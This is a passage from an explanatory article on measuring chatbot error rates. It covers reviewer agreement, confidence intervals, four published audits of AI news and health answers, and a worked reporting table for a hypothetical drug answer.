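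A third reviewer can settle disagreements, but the published kappa should be calculated from the original labels. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers found every error, since both may miss the same ones. Planting known errors in the answers before review makes it possible to estimate how many the reviewers miss.

### How precise the rate is

An audit covers only a sample of possible answers, so its rate needs a *confidence interval*. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* answers, the simplest formula is:

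*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 45% of 300 answers contain an error:

- standard error: √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.029
- margin: 1.96 × 0.029 ≈ 0.056
- interval: about 39% to 51%

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the 300 answers came from 30 questions asked ten times each, and each question always got the same verdict, the audit would have only 30 independent results and the interval would be about 27% to 63%. In practice, verdicts on repeated answers fall somewhere between independent and identical. A simple solution is to calculate an error rate for each question and base the interval on how much those 30 rates vary.

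Finding no errors of a given kind doesn't show that there are none. If reviewers find no invented facts in 300 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300 is a standard approximation).

The interval accounts only for random variation from sampling, not for reviewers' mistakes or for differences between the test questions and the ones people ask.

### Four published audits

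#### The EBU and the BBC

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the audit *News Integrity in AI Assistants* with the BBC in October 2025. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters also added questions on local news. Journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions.

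Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. The table gives the main types, calculated from the EBU's counts.

| Problem | Significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 25% |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 31% |
| Missing context | 14% | 31% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 17% |

The EBU's own figure for significant accuracy problems is 20%, because it includes misquotation.

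The figures for missing context are the most useful for counting near-correct errors, because an omission can't be a fabrication. In one case, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, so the answer implied a share of 11% instead of 86%. Copilot, which tended to write the shortest answers, had a significant context problem in 23% of them, compared with about 10% to 13% for the other assistants.

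The accuracy figures combine near-correct errors with invented ones. Gemini said a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when it would only ban their sale and supply. Perplexity made up two quotations in an answer about a strike and altered a third. The EBU doesn't count the two types separately, so its results can't show which was more common.

Gemini also raised the overall rate. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three averaged about 34%. The prompts may explain part of this. They asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's work where possible, and the EBU suggests that this instruction may be why Gemini often claimed to have done so without linking to any of it.

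The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance alone would put nearly all the sets between 36% and 54%. The chatbots may have done worse in some languages, or some journalists may have been stricter, and without a kappa it is hard to tell which. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

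The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have been published. The companies' replies are hard to find. The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* mentions only that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously acknowledged the problem of hallucinations.

#### BMJ Open

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 and published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 responses problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly").

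CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad medical advice. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate of poor answers doesn't apply to ordinary health questions.

The sample is also too small to rank the chatbots. Grok had the highest rate of problematic answers at 58%, but with 50 answers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72%. ChatGPT's 52% and Meta AI's 50% are well within that range.

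The ratings measure how problematic an answer was, not the type of error it contained. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a mixture of false and missing information, so the 49.6% can't be divided into near-correct and invented errors. The article title *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* contains a near-correct error, because "wrong" is stronger than "somewhat problematic" and "AI health answers" is much broader than answers to questions designed to provoke bad answers.

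#### Forum AI

In May 2026, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, published *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of 12,542 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs. About 30% of the responses contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

With so many responses, the 30% figure has a margin of error of only about one percentage point. The larger uncertainty is whether the grading was right. The grading was done by AI judges, though Forum AI calls the responses "expert-judged". The company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time.

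That figure is hard to interpret without kappa. If the experts and the judges each failed 30% of the answers, they would agree on 58% by chance, and kappa would be 0.67. If each failed 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be only 0.22.

Forum AI rated 90% of answers about the US midterm elections as flawed, including those with a partisan slant or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so about 54% of the answers counted as flawed for their slant or sources alone.

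Many of the factual errors that Forum AI describes are close to correct, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by one day. Grok said that Iran had no effective navy or air force left, when public reporting described the country's capabilities as degraded. Claude attributed two of Adelita Grijalva's quotations to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. But the 30% is a total for all factual errors, with no separate count of inventions.

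The company also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, "were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors". The announcement gives little evidence for this, though it would fit the experiments in which citations raised trust. Claude had the best average source quality and a high error rate, but Grok had a slightly higher error rate and cited commercial sources, such as retailers and investment banks, in 74% of its responses. Four chatbots are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would compare polished and plain answers from the same chatbot.

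Anthropic told reporters that it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

#### Full Fact

The most recent audit, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, focuses on how answers change over time. The charity's staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, then labelled the responses by hand. They assessed accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics.

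TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok and dates the audit's start to mid-July 2026. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years, so 2022 was the correct answer until the 2025 win. A single-day audit would have recorded each of these chatbots as either right or wrong and missed the change between days.

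Another answer was wrong even though its arithmetic was correct. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to and including 1 August. The result, 12,210, still included the people who arrived on 1 August.

Several chatbots also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations, which is a dropped exception. Most of these examples are near-correct errors rather than inventions. However, Full Fact's summary describes patterns but gives no error rate, and 22 questions about British life are too few to estimate one for chatbots in general.

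### Why the headline rates can't be compared

The rates of 45%, 49.6% and 30% measure different things.

| Audit | Questions | Who graded the answers | What the main result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 30 from real news searches | Journalists | Answers with any significant problem: 45% |
| BMJ Open | 50 designed to draw out misinformation | Two experts for each topic | Answers rated "somewhat" or "highly" problematic: 49.6% |
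| Forum AI | 3,136 on news and public affairs | AI judges | Answers with any factual error: about 30% |
| Full Fact | 22 asked every day | Fact checkers | Patterns in five areas, such as timeliness |

The EBU's 45% and Forum AI's 30% measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that chatbots improved between the two audits. The EBU's figure includes problems such as poor sourcing and excludes minor inaccuracies. The nearest match to Forum AI's figure is the 48% of the EBU's answers that had any inaccuracy, minor or significant. Even these two figures come from different questions, chatbots and graders.

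Repeating one audit with as few changes as possible gives a safer comparison. In the BBC's first round, in December 2024, 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem. In its part of the 2025 audit, 37% of 237 answers did. The 95% interval for this 14-point fall is about 6 to 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the questions were different, and the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second.

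### Old models and missing human baselines

AI companies can fairly object that they have already replaced the models that audits describe. The BMJ Open results were 14 months old when they came out. The EBU tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had replaced as the free default before the report appeared. Neither headline rate should be quoted as current.

The objection applies less to the kinds of error. Full Fact found outdated figures and missing caveats in the summer of 2026, much as the EBU had a year earlier. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' questions even as accuracy improved. Omissions may therefore decline more slowly than false statements, though these audits can't establish that.

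Another objection is that people make mistakes too. After the BBC's first round, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* suggested that future studies use independent reviewers and compare chatbots with people. The EBU accepts that all news organisations occasionally make errors of the kinds it measured, but it didn't measure how often. So we can tell from the 45% figure that the chatbots had many problems, but not whether a reader would do better with news articles.

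Peters and Chin-Yee showed that such comparisons are possible, using expert summaries. For drug X, an auditor could have pharmacists answer the same questions from the same sources, then mix their answers with the chatbot's and remove the names before reviewers see them. The reviewers may still recognise the chatbot's style, so the auditor should ask them to guess who wrote each answer and report how often they were right.

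A chatbot that makes fewer errors than people could still need better checks. News organisations can publish a correction for all their readers, but a chatbot's wrong answer may reach only one person, and nobody else will know to correct it.

### A reporting table

The results should come with the list of questions, the model versions and dates, the number of repeats, the kappa for each kind of error and a confidence interval for each rate. The main table can show errors by kind and severity. The table below covers only the constructed answer about drug X, from the point of view of a patient deciding whether to take it.

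The table counts each kind of error once per answer, at its most severe. In an audit of 300 answers, each cell would contain the number of answers with that error, and dividing by 300 would give the rate. The last row counts each answer once, by its worst error. Reviewers could dispute some of the labels. For example, a reviewer who thought "It also prevents strokes" might lead patients to stop another stroke medicine would call that error serious.

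| Kind of error | Minor | Significant | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong date or other metadata error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overstated finding | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal overreach | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False consensus | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropped exception | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stripped context | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Answers, by worst error** | **0** | **0** | **1** |
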